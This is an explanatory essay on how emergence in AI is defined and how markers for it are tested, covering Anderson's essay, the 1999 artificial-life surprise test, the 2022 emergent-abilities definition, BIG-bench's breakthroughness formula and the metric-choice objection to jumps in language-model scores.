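# Benchmarks and milestones for detecting emergence in AI: how they are defined and tested

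## What emergence means in AI and what a marker of it must do

Emergence occurs when a whole system has a property that its parts or smaller versions lack. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) gives the example of a piece of gold, which is shiny even though a single gold atom is not. In artificial intelligence, the word covers skills that large language models have and small ones lack, coordination within groups of programs, and the possible arrival of general intelligence or consciousness in a machine.

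Anyone who claims that something has emerged needs a sign of it, such as a test score, a rearrangement inside a network or a statistic about a group. A marker is such a sign together with the rule for interpreting it. Some markers are milestones, which are stated results that their proposers would accept as showing that the property has arrived. Whether markers work matters in practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities at a certain size, which would be harder to handle than a gradual improvement. It is hard to establish whether a marker works while researchers disagree about what it should detect.

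### Networks, loss and scale

The systems discussed here are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the parameters to bring the two closer. For a large language model, the desired output is the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). Programmers specify how the network learns, but they don't enter facts by hand, and they find out what it can do after training it.

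Training loss measures how badly a network predicts its training text, so a lower loss is better. Scale refers to the amount of computation used in training, the number of parameters and the amount of data. As scale increases, loss falls smoothly, and researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to this decline.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a list of arithmetic problems scored by the percentage a model gets right. Benchmark scores also tend to rise with scale, but on individual tasks they can rise much less smoothly than loss falls.

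### Three uses of the word

Addition is a common example of an ability that appears as models grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites results on three-digit sums, where a model with six billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. In 2022 researchers, most of them at Google, gave the standard definition of an emergent ability in this sense, as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. This definition compares a system with smaller systems of the same type.

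An older use of the word compares a whole with its parts, whether or not the whole grows. McKenzie's example from social science is a model that Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Red and blue residents occupy squares on a grid, with some squares vacant. A resident moves to a nearby vacant square if too few of the eight squares around it hold residents of its own colour. When every resident wants only about 30% of its neighbours to share its colour, the residents still end up in heavily segregated blocks, though none of them prefers segregation. In AI, the corresponding cases are groups of agents (programs built on language models that act and exchange messages) that solve a task no member can solve alone.

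"Emergence" can also refer to the appearance of a property that belongs to a system as a whole. Consciousness is the usual example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* entry notes that it is often said to emerge from the brain. In AI, the most common candidate is general intelligence. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish it from mere capability using the example of the calculator, which has outperformed people at arithmetic for decades. They don't consider the calculator intelligent because it cannot draw analogies between the things it computes or rework its rules into new ones. If they are right, high scores on many separate tasks would not amount to intelligence, and a marker for it would have to measure something else.

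Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. A jump from 8% to 80% at addition is not evidence that a model is conscious, and ten copies of an old model can organise themselves without any of them improving. Popular accounts confuse these claims. CSET quotes a *60 Minutes* voiceover about AI systems "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", and points out that no scientific definition of emergence has ever included self-teaching.

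### Anderson's essay and the missing definition

Much of the writing on emergence in AI goes back to *More Is Different*, a short essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the world from them. "At each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", he wrote, and he argued that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

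His simplest illustration is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with nitrogen at the tip and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen can leak through the base to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out, about 30 billion times a second. The laws of quantum mechanics treat the pyramid and its inverse alike, so an ammonia molecule in a truly stationary state must be an equal mix of both. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of some 40 atoms, made by a living thing, spirals one way and never inverts. All these molecules obey the same symmetrical laws, but at some point in the series the symmetry no longer predicts the molecule's shape.

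It is difficult to say exactly where a transition occurs. Anderson held that sharp transitions are mathematically exact only in infinitely large systems, and that something like an atomic nucleus only approaches the behaviour of a large body. Neural networks are finite, so his theory does not imply that they have perfectly sharp thresholds.

The essay does not contain the word "emergence". According to McKenzie, the philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced it as a scientific term in 1875, and Anderson first used it in print in 1981. British philosophers who followed Lewes, including C. D. Broad, discussed emergence at length in connection with consciousness before the essay appeared. CSET traces the term's path into AI through Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist. Inspired by the essay, he defined emergence as qualitative change arising from quantitative increases in scale, and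 the 2022 paper on language models drew on his work.

Krakauer and colleagues consider a phenomenon emergent in Anderson's sense when a new and much shorter description of the system becomes good enough to predict it, as fluid dynamics predicts water without tracking molecules. They see no need for the change to be abrupt. McKenzie uses examples from physics to show that either abruptness or novelty can occur without the other. When water boils, its density changes discontinuously, yet liquid and gas differ only in degree, and a suitable path of pressures and temperatures can turn the liquid into gas with no jump. Glasses acquire novel properties through a smooth crossover. For a user who cares about novelty, a marker that looks only for jumps would therefore flag some changes that are not novel and miss some that are.

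McKenzie writes that there is no consensus about what emergence is or how to define it, and Krakauer and colleagues say the same at the start of their account. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, take the milder view that the existing definitions "disagree less about what emergence *is* than about where to look for it". That may be fair as intellectual history, but it is little help to someone testing a marker, because people who look in different places reach different conclusions about the same system.

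The position paper *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) gives an idea of the spread. It lists four meanings of "emergent property" in research on language models alone:

- a property the model shows although nobody explicitly trained it for that;
- a property the model learned from its training data;
- a property absent in smaller models and present in larger ones;
- a property that appears sharply, at a scale nobody could foresee.

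The paper treats the first two as opposites.

### The four parts of a marker

A marker has four parts and can fail at any of them. A household smoke detector is a useful comparison because it has the same four parts.

| Part | Smoke detector | Jump in an addition score |
|---|---|---|
| Property claimed | Something is burning | The model has acquired an ability that smaller models lack |
| Quantity measured | Density of smoke in a small chamber | Percentage of sums answered correctly |
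| Threshold | A set density sounds the alarm | A score well above random guessing |
| Evidence that the threshold tracks the property | Trials with real fires and with none | No agreed set of cases to try it on |

Vagueness does the most damage when it concerns the property being claimed. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) notes that broad concepts such as "reasoning" and "creativity" have several reasonable definitions, so it is often unclear what an evaluation should measure. "Emergence" is at least as vague. To address this problem, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) borrows a framework from political science with four levels. The first is the background concept, which covers the various meanings associated with a word. The second is the systematized concept, which is one explicit formulation. The third is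 the instruments that measure it, and the fourth is the resulting measurements. The framework separates disagreements about whether a formulation captures what people care about from disagreements about whether an instrument measures that formulation. Improving the instrument can settle only the second kind.

The quantity a test measures is almost never the property its users want to know about. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that benchmarks are of interest only as estimates of a capability; policymakers, for example, do not much care how a system does on one particular set of mathematics problems. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), researchers developed formal assessments of it because they wanted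 tests for things, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly.

Researchers can check whether a benchmark measures a property by asking whether its tasks cover all the important aspects of that property, or whether its scores correlate with scores on tests of similar things and not with scores on tests of different things. They can also pool many benchmarks of the same capability, which can average out faults that differ between benchmarks but not faults they share. An obvious candidate for a shared fault in language-model benchmarks is contamination, the presence of test questions or close relatives of them in the training data. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* cites evidence that GPT models of the time scored higher on older benchmarks than on newly released ones.

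Setting a threshold for emergence is also difficult. Ancient philosophers asked which grain of sand, when removed, makes a heap stop being a heap, and McKenzie raises the same problem about how many atoms of gold it takes to be shiny. A somewhat arbitrary threshold can still be useful. The maker of a smoke detector also picks a number, and can defend it by showing what happens at that setting and at others.

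### Why the test cases are in dispute

The defence works because fires are easy to recognise. A tester burns a pile of paper under the detector, then burns some toast, then leaves the detector alone for a week. In each trial the tester knows, without consulting the detector, whether there was a fire. This knowledge is called ground truth. The tester can use it to count false positives, where the alarm sounds without a fire, and false negatives, where there is a fire but no alarm. If toast sets off the alarm too often, the maker raises the threshold.

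To do the same for a marker of emergence, a tester would need a collection of AI systems already sorted into those that have the emergent property and those that lack it. But different definitions of emergence sort the same systems very differently. CSET observes that, in the sense used in the study of complex systems, every ability a neural network attains is emergent, because people design only the network's basic structure and the training algorithm. By that definition, there are no negative cases among trained networks, so a marker that always answered "yes" would always be correct. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* considers a much stricter definition, under which a property is emergent only if the model saw no training data for it. Nobody outside the company can show this for a commercial model whose training data is secret. For open models, the paper found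 no method that could trace an output back to all the text that might have prompted it, and it concluded that there was no evidence of any emergent property in the strict sense.

In the paper's chess example, ChatGPT could produce plausible moves, though often illegal ones. This ability may count as emergent if the definition requires only that developers did not know they were training for it. It does not count if the training data must contain nothing of the kind, because the web is full of chess games. A marker that flags the chess playing could therefore be a success under the first definition but would be a false positive under the second.

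Testing a marker of emergence is circular because choosing the test cases requires deciding which ones are emergent, which is what the marker is meant to determine. If testers sort the cases by the marker's own definition, a good result is guaranteed. A bad result on cases sorted by a rival definition would show only that the two definitions differ.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, complain that informal claims of emergence are "impossible to compare or even meaningfully dispute". They therefore count a system's behaviour as emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. Because this definition is precise, researchers can test a marker based on it by building artificial data that contain such information and checking whether the calculation finds it. A good result would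 show that the marker detects emergence in this sense, but it would not give a critic who defines emergence differently a reason to adopt the definition.

Nearly everyone would also classify some cases the same way. Total mass and total charge are the sums of what the parts contribute, and McKenzie uses them as examples of properties that are not emergent. An untrained network, whose parameters are still random, is a reasonable negative case for most claims about learned abilities. Superconductivity and the flocking of birds are agreed positive cases, but AI benchmarks such as arithmetic tests cannot be applied to them. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate a test's error rates without any ground truth, but they require further assumptions. False positives are therefore easier to catch than false negatives for most markers of emergence in AI. A marker that detects emergence in an untrained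 network is probably wrong under almost any definition, but a negative result on a trained network can always be defended by adopting a stricter definition.

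## The 1999 surprise test from artificial life

Long before language models existed, researchers in artificial life were claiming emergence without an agreed definition. They build systems that behave in lifelike ways, such as simulated insect colonies and robots that move in groups. By the late 1990s they were reporting emergent behaviour so freely that the roboticist Ronald Arkin complained of people invoking emergence "in an almost mystical sense". In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999) feared that overuse would discredit the word. They observed that when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer starts debugging, but an artificial-life researcher may record "emergent behavior" without looking for the cause. Because no definition had won acceptance, they proposed a "certification mark", a set of conditions that a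 system should meet before anyone calls it emergent.

### Design, observation and surprise

The test involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person. It has three clauses:

- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
- **Observation.** The observer knows the design fully, but describes the behaviour of the whole running system in a language L2.
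- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions programmed in L1 and the behaviour described in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

"Language" here means roughly a vocabulary. One of the paper's examples is Langton's ant, a simulated creature that moves one cell at a time on a grid of black and white cells. After each move, the ant makes a quarter turn, going left if the cell it has reached is black and right if it is white, and then switches that cell to the other colour. L1 needs only the words used in these rules. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. Observers call this pattern a "highway", a word that belongs to L2 and does not appear in the rules.

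The observer must know the design, so someone who is surprised only because nobody told them the ant's rule doesn't count. Brief surprise also counts for little, because Ronald and colleagues point out that people are easily surprised. What matters is how hard the observer has to work to connect L1 with L2. A bug in the accounting program would usually fail the test for this reason, since the programmer stops being puzzled on finding it. But the paper gives no scale or cut-off for this effort.

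### The four verdicts

The conference paper applies the test to four systems, and a longer journal version covers eight.

The first example is a simulated wasp colony. Each wasp moves through a three-dimensional lattice and places bricks, following a fixed table that specifies what to do for each arrangement of bricks the wasp can see nearby. Together, the wasps build structures that an observer would describe in architectural terms and that look strikingly like real nests. Ronald and colleagues knew the rules and still marvelled at the nests, so the colony passed the test. Langton's ant passed for the same reason.

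Simulated birds were harder to classify. In Craig Reynolds's 1987 program, each bird follows three steering rules: avoid crowding nearby birds, match their average heading, and move toward their average position. The resulting flock can part around an obstacle and reunite behind it. The 1999 paper calls this a clear case of emergence in 1987, but adds that one could argue it no longer passes the test, because computer graphics had made the technique so common that it had stopped surprising people.

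The only example to fail the test outright was a mobile robot with two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls. When both operate at once, the robot follows the wall. Luc Steels called this emergent in 1994 because the robot does not sense whether it is keeping a constant distance from the wall, and neither control system uses that category. Ronald and colleagues agreed that describing wall following takes a different vocabulary from describing the two behaviours, but they failed the robot because an observer who knows about those behaviours can easily deduce what it will do.

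### Whose surprise counts

The authors were also the observers, and they describe each verdict as their own assertion about whether they are surprised. They did not ask a panel to judge the systems, measure how long anyone took to connect the rules with the behaviour, or include a control case that everybody agrees is not emergent. Sipper (2013), in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"*, restated the three clauses unchanged and applied them to programs that evolve by a computer version of natural selection. He also relied on personal evidence and wrote that he could attest to many surprises in his own work.

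A larger panel would make the verdicts more representative, but it would not supply ground truth, because under the 1999 test an observer's surprise is part of what makes a system emergent. A verdict is mistaken if the observer misreports the surprise or misunderstands the design. But if two competent observers react differently to Langton's ant, the test gives no reason to call either reaction a false positive or a false negative.

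The flocking case complicates the test because the three rules and the flock they produce did not change between 1987 and 1999. Ronald and colleagues accept that the diagnosis depends on how sophisticated the observer is. A verdict therefore needs a date and a description of the observer, much as calling something "new" does.

It is also unclear whether the observers had learned how the rules produce the behaviour. The surprise clause concerns whether that causal link is obvious. Widespread use can make a flock familiar without making the link easier to follow, just as most people are unsurprised by aeroplanes but could not explain lift. If surprise fades through familiarity alone, the test result changes even though observers understand the link no better. The mathematician Barry Cooper noticed a similar effect when he applied the test to mathematical insight in *Definability in the Real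 Universe* (2011). His example was Henri Poincaré, who had failed to solve a problem for a fortnight when the solution came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. Cooper granted that such surprises may become less striking over a lifetime, but thought them still worthy of surprise and judged the clause satisfied. Strictly, the example falls outside the test, because nobody constructed Poincaré's brain and no observer fully knows its design.

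### The disagreement with Steels

By Steels's own criterion, a behaviour is emergent if describing it requires categories that are not needed to describe the components. This is close to the 1999 test without the requirement of surprise. One advantage is that a behaviour still counts as emergent after people get used to the robot, although someone has to decide which categories a description needs.

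Both sides agree about how the robot works and what it does, but they disagree about which concept to measure. An experiment could test whether engineers who know about the two simple behaviours predict wall following before they see it. If nearly all of them did, Ronald and colleagues would have better evidence that surprise is absent. Steels could accept that result and keep his verdict, because his definition doesn't include surprise.

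### The defence of an informal test

Ronald and colleagues modeled their test for emergence on Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. They read Turing's test as a deliberately informal substitute for a definition of intelligence, and thought it had served AI researchers well for almost half a century. They did not claim to have settled what emergence is. An operational test of this kind specifies what people must do before they apply a word, so people can follow it while still disagreeing about what the word means.

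The disagreement over the robot supports this defence to some extent. Two researchers who disagree about emergence may not know why until the clauses show them that they agree about the two vocabularies and differ over surprise. The comparison with Turing's test is less convincing as a defence of the verdicts. Whoever set up Turing's conversation can check whether the judge correctly identified the machine, but nobody can check whether an observer ought to have been surprised.

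Peter Cariani had described emergence relative to a model as occurring when a system's behaviour deviates from an observer's model of it. Ronald and colleagues suggest a fix based on this view, writing that researchers who hold it would want to record their expectations before diagnosing emergence. This would guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was predictable once it is known. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about evolving programs, notes that this bias often makes it hard to appreciate another person's surprise. Readers could at least use the written record to check that the outcome differed from what the researcher expected.

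But recording expectations would also make the test measure failed predictions instead of the gap in explanation that the original clause describes. A programmer who writes steering rules to make a flock expects a flock, so the result would fail the revised test, even in 1987, although the programmer may not know how the rules let the birds part and reunite around an obstacle. A review of research on complex systems, *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems*, calls the surprise condition highly controversial and attributes this mainly to different definitions of "surprise".

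### Neural networks and product testing

The difference between the two kinds of surprise is clearest when the test is applied to neural networks. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, considered networks that sort inputs into classes, such as those that recognise handwritten characters. L1 describes the artificial neurons, their connections and the connection strengths. L2 describes which inputs the network assigns to which class. An observer who knows every connection strength still marvels that the network can classify patterns it has never seen, and cannot fully explain this ability or predict the network's output without doing the exact computation. Ronald and Sipper concluded that such classifiers are emergent.

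The engineer who trained the network expected it to work, however. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning one's own surprise party. They contrast it with "unsurprise", which a customer wants from a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor, and with "surprising surprise", which takes the observer completely by surprise. A classifier that performs as hoped would pass the original test but fail the version based on recorded expectations.

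They also gave the emergence label to robots whose behaviour, including wall following, evolves through a computer version of natural selection. Wall following therefore passed the test when it evolved, although it had failed when a designer produced it by combining two simple mechanisms. This is consistent with the test, since the evolved robot is harder for the observer to explain, but it means that the label describes how well people understand a mechanism more than what the machine can do.

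Ronald and Sipper argued that if a product contains any technology that meets the test's criteria for emergence, the company should stringently review the product's testing before approving the design for production. A conventional product needs relatively little testing because classical engineering rests on theories whose limits are known. Their earlier paper, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, illustrates the danger of emergent technology with an invented story. An engineer uses a neural network to build a face scanner for a city hall, and it recognises 98.5% of faces in laboratory tests but only 2.3% on its first day at the entrance. The engineer eventually traces the failure to the lighting, but cannot explain it in terms of neurons and connection strengths, and can only retrain the network on location.

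For this purpose, the test has to pick out products that are likely to fail in ways their makers did not foresee, even if it is wrong about emergence. An investigator could check this by asking designers how well they can explain their products, then comparing the answers with later failures. Ronald and Sipper reported no such comparison. Their real example was the Apple Newton, a handheld computer. A newspaper comic strip mocked its handwriting recogniser across the United States.

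Their distinction between two sorts of difficulty also limits what can be predicted from the label. The time an evolutionary algorithm takes to find a way to pack goods may vary widely, but anyone can inspect the finished packing and see that it works, so the surprise affects the engineer and not the customer. A system that shares work among web servers, however, may run well and then degrade badly under heavy load. A rule requiring equal review of both kinds of product would be cautious but would not rank their risks. It would also cover every neural-network classifier, so a company could not use it to decide which of two networks needs more testing. And if surprise fades with familiarity, a company that relied on it would relax its checks while the product remained just as hard to explain.

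### Alternatives to surprise

One way to avoid relying on surprise is to ask what an emergent feature can do. Boschetti and Gray, in *A Turing test for emergence*, associate causal power with control. In their account, a process has causal power if acting on it changes its effects. They distinguish three levels.

- **Pattern formation** produces features that an observer can recognise but cannot act on directly. Their example is a glider in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules update the cells of a grid. A glider is a shape that travels across the grid, and changing its behaviour requires rewriting the rules for the cells.
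- **Intrinsic emergence** produces features that the system itself uses. Traders respond to a market price that their own trades have created, and a government can influence them by intervening in the market.
- **Causal emergence** produces something that people can control without dealing with its parts. Someone who wants a friend to play music can simply ask, and needn't reprogram the friend's cells.

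This scheme replaces a question about feelings with one about interventions, but the flock example shows that the new question is also hard to test. Placing an obstacle in the birds' path changes the flock's course, which looks like control of the flock, but the birds may only be following their individual rules. Boschetti and Gray say that there are reasonable arguments on both sides, and conclude that what matters is whether people perceive themselves as having causal control. Their alternative to the surprised observer therefore still depends on an observer. They also propose a variant of Turing's test, in which a human tries to tell a computer program from another process with causal emergence, though they do not suggest actually running it.

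Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, distinguish what an observer can see from what is hidden inside a system. In their example, six evenly spaced dots move around a circle at constant speed. The dots could be points on one rigid rotating object, which involves no emergence. They could be separate objects moved by the same external forces, which Vega and Nowzari class as "nominal" emergence because the objects do not respond to one another. Or they could be robots with a single sensor, each turning one way when it sees another robot and the opposite way when it doesn't. This counts as "weak" emergence because the circle arises from feedback between the robots. The dots' recorded positions would be identical in all three cases, so two observers with different beliefs about the mechanism could classify the same system differently.

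Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence is ultimately subjective, but much of the disagreement in their example of the circling dots comes from missing information. Once both observers learn whether the dots respond to one another, they reach the same answer under the definitions. In the 1999 test, the observers already know the design of a system such as Langton's ant, but they can still disagree because one finds the design's consequences easier to work out than the other does.

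Other researchers accept that emergence is relative to an observer but specify the observer more exactly. *Detection and emergence* (2011) defines levels of organisation by what an observer's detectors can pick up, and the observer can be a computing device or a scientific model. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* offers a mathematical version in which emergence depends on the observer's formal knowledge but not on the choice of programming language or method of measurement. With an observer specified this way, flocking would not stop counting as emergent just because it had become familiar, and two laboratories could test the same system and compare results. They would still have to agree on how much the observer should know, since a phenomenon that is emergent for one observer can be reducible for another with more knowledge.

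## Jumps in ability as language models grow

Researchers who study language models usually look for emergence by plotting models' scores on a task against the models' scale, rather than by asking an observer to report surprise. A score that stays flat across the smaller models and then climbs counts as a sign that an ability has emerged. According to Berti and colleagues, the field's central dispute is whether these jumps are real.

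### The 2022 definition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They expect performance, plotted against scale, to stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a critical scale, then rise substantially above that level. They measure scale mainly by training compute, counted in FLOPs (the arithmetic operations used in training). Parameter counts give similar curves because developers had increased compute and parameters roughly in proportion.

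Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Their test still depends on expectations, as the 1999 surprise test did, but anyone can reconstruct the expectation by drawing a line through the small models' scores. However, an ability that looks unpredictable from flat exam scores may be predictable from another measurement of the same models, and much of the later dispute is about this possibility.

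The definition gives no figure for "substantially above random" and does not specify how small the smaller models must be. In a blog post the following year, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei granted that most abilities count as emergent if the comparison includes models with one or two parameters, since such models can only guess. He credited Tal Linzen with suggesting that researchers set a minimum size, though he doubted that many people were worried about it.

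### Evidence from 2020 to 2022

Wei and colleagues surveyed results that other researchers had published. Most of these results involve few-shot prompting, in which a tester gives a model a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model continues the text without further training. The survey includes graphs of eight few-shot tasks across five model families, each a set of models with similar designs but different sizes.

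The standard example is three-digit addition, where accuracy jumps from 8% to 80% as models grow within the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI released in 2020. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues plotted this jump in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They see no contradiction between it and the smooth fall in loss, because one task is a tiny part of everything a language model predicts. They compare performance on one task to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

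Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the size at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge in GPT-3, although the model still gets 92% of the additions wrong at that size. This fits the definition, which requires only better-than-chance accuracy, because two three-digit numbers have about 1,800 possible sums and a blind guess would almost never be right. Someone who wanted reliable arithmetic would put the threshold at 175 billion parameters or higher. GPT-3 has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell from the data how steeply accuracy rose between those sizes.

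Other examples are less dramatic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 topics, random guessing scores 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than six billion parameters all scored below 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. On a programming test, the share of generated programs that solved a problem rose from 6% to 13% when a Google model doubled in size from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues count this as abrupt because the previous hundredfold increase in size had brought very little improvement, though it is much further from a qualitative change than the addition result.

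If scores on a test stay flat as models grow, the models tested so far lack the ability, but a larger one may have it. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed.

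The scale at which an ability appears also differs between model families. On an arithmetic benchmark from 2022, scores rose from near zero at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while a LaMDA model with 137 billion and the GPT-3 model with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data and design may explain this, and they accept that an ability has no fixed scale at which it appears.

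The 2022 survey "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" extends the definition of emergence to techniques that help only large models. For instance, training models to follow written instructions made those with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but improved those with around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. The sizes in the survey record how particular models performed at the time and are a poor guide to what models of the same size can do today.

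### BIG-bench's two formulas

The arithmetic benchmark came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks released in 2022. Because nobody can reliably judge hundreds of curves by eye, BIG-bench introduced two formulas that each reduce a curve to a number. Both take the scores on one task, ordered from the smallest model to the largest.

The top half of each formula is the signed range. This is the highest score minus the lowest, with a plus sign if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest does, and a minus sign otherwise. The bottom half is a typical step from one model size to the next. The formulas differ only in how they calculate the typical step:

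Linearity = signed range ÷ √(mean of the squared steps)

Breakthroughness = signed range ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

A single very large step raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median (the middle value). If one step accounts for most of the improvement, linearity will be low and breakthroughness high. Three invented series illustrate this.

| Scores, smallest model to largest | Signed range | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
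|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.60 | 0.58 | 2.1 | 37 |
| 0.02, 0.165, 0.31, 0.455, 0.60 | 0.58 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.021, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 40 |

In the top row, the steps are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.55, and their squares are 0, 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.3025. The median of the squares is the midpoint of the middle two, 0.00025, and its square root is about 0.0158. Dividing the overall improvement, 0.58, by 0.0158 gives a breakthroughness of about 37. When the same improvement is spread evenly over the five models, every step is 0.145 and both formulas give 4. The formulas work as intended in these two cases.

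In the bottom row, the largest model gets 6% right where the smallest got 2%. This may be a fluctuation or a small real gain, but hardly anyone would say the model has acquired the ability. The steps are 0, 0.001, −0.001 and 0.04, so the root of the median square is only 0.001, and the breakthroughness is 40. This four-point rise outranks a jump from 5% to 60% because breakthroughness does not depend on how large the improvement is. Dividing every score in the top row by ten would leave its breakthroughness at 37. If more than half of the steps are exactly zero, which can easily happen when several small models get nothing right, the formula divides by zero and gives no result.

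Breakthroughness also depends on the number of models. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The last model is far ahead of the others, but the breakthroughness is only 8.5. Ten models that improve in equal steps would get 9. Ranking by breakthroughness therefore makes sense only among curves with the same number of model sizes. A user would also want to set a minimum improvement that exceeds the measurement error.

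Other researchers adopted the terms "linear" and "breakthrough". *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), for example, identifies 12 BIG-bench tasks with a linear pattern and six with a breakthrough pattern.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match, a common metric, gives a point only if the whole answer is right, so the expected score is p¹⁰. Researchers can also score the same answers by counting the wrong tokens.

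| Probability p of each token being right | Expected exact-match score | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in equal steps, the number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps. Exact match rises from 0.001 to 0.35, but more than two thirds of that increase comes in the last step. Someone who saw only the exact-match column might conclude that the first two models lacked the ability and the last one had it.

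Schaeffer and colleagues assume, following scaling laws, that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. They write the loss as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of p, the probability the model gave to that token, p equals exp(−(N/c)^α). Exact-match accuracy on an answer of L tokens is then roughly p^L. All these quantities change smoothly with N, but for long answers exact-match accuracy stays close to zero and then climbs steeply.

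A small test makes the rise in scores look more abrupt. Models with true scores of 0.001 and 0.006 will each probably get nothing right on 100 questions, although the second is six times better. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. The third factor they identify is a shortage of large models, which leaves only one or two points on the steep part of the curve.

They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. A more serious limitation is that the argument assumes a smooth p. Scaling laws describe average loss over a huge body of text, and p on the digits of a sum could still change suddenly within that average, as Ganguli and colleagues point out for individual tasks. The arithmetic shows that a smooth p can produce an apparent jump, but measurements are needed to establish whether p was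 smooth on a given task.

Wei and colleagues had already made some of these measurements in 2022. They warned that scoring by exact match could make gradual gains look like emergence, and they found that the loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

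### Tests on GPT-3 arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family because the public could query it. Four sizes were available in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance rose sharply with scale when the answer had four or five digits. The paper reported smooth improvement under token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Testing on more questions to check whether the small models really scored zero showed that every model did better than chance. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically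 and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as expected if each token has the same independent chance of being wrong.

The result from the larger test matters for the 2022 definition, which requires that smaller models lack the ability. If a small model gets a few sums in a thousand right, more than guessing would produce, the ability is weak in that model but not absent. The smaller test gave a false negative because it had too few questions.

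Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps went away. They note that the graphs of edit distance still have irregularities, and that the graphs from the larger test use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a qualitative match between the model and the data, without error bounds or a statistical test. These are fair complaints about how much the experiment established. It tested only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the results cannot distinguish a smooth curve from one that bends suddenly in that gap.

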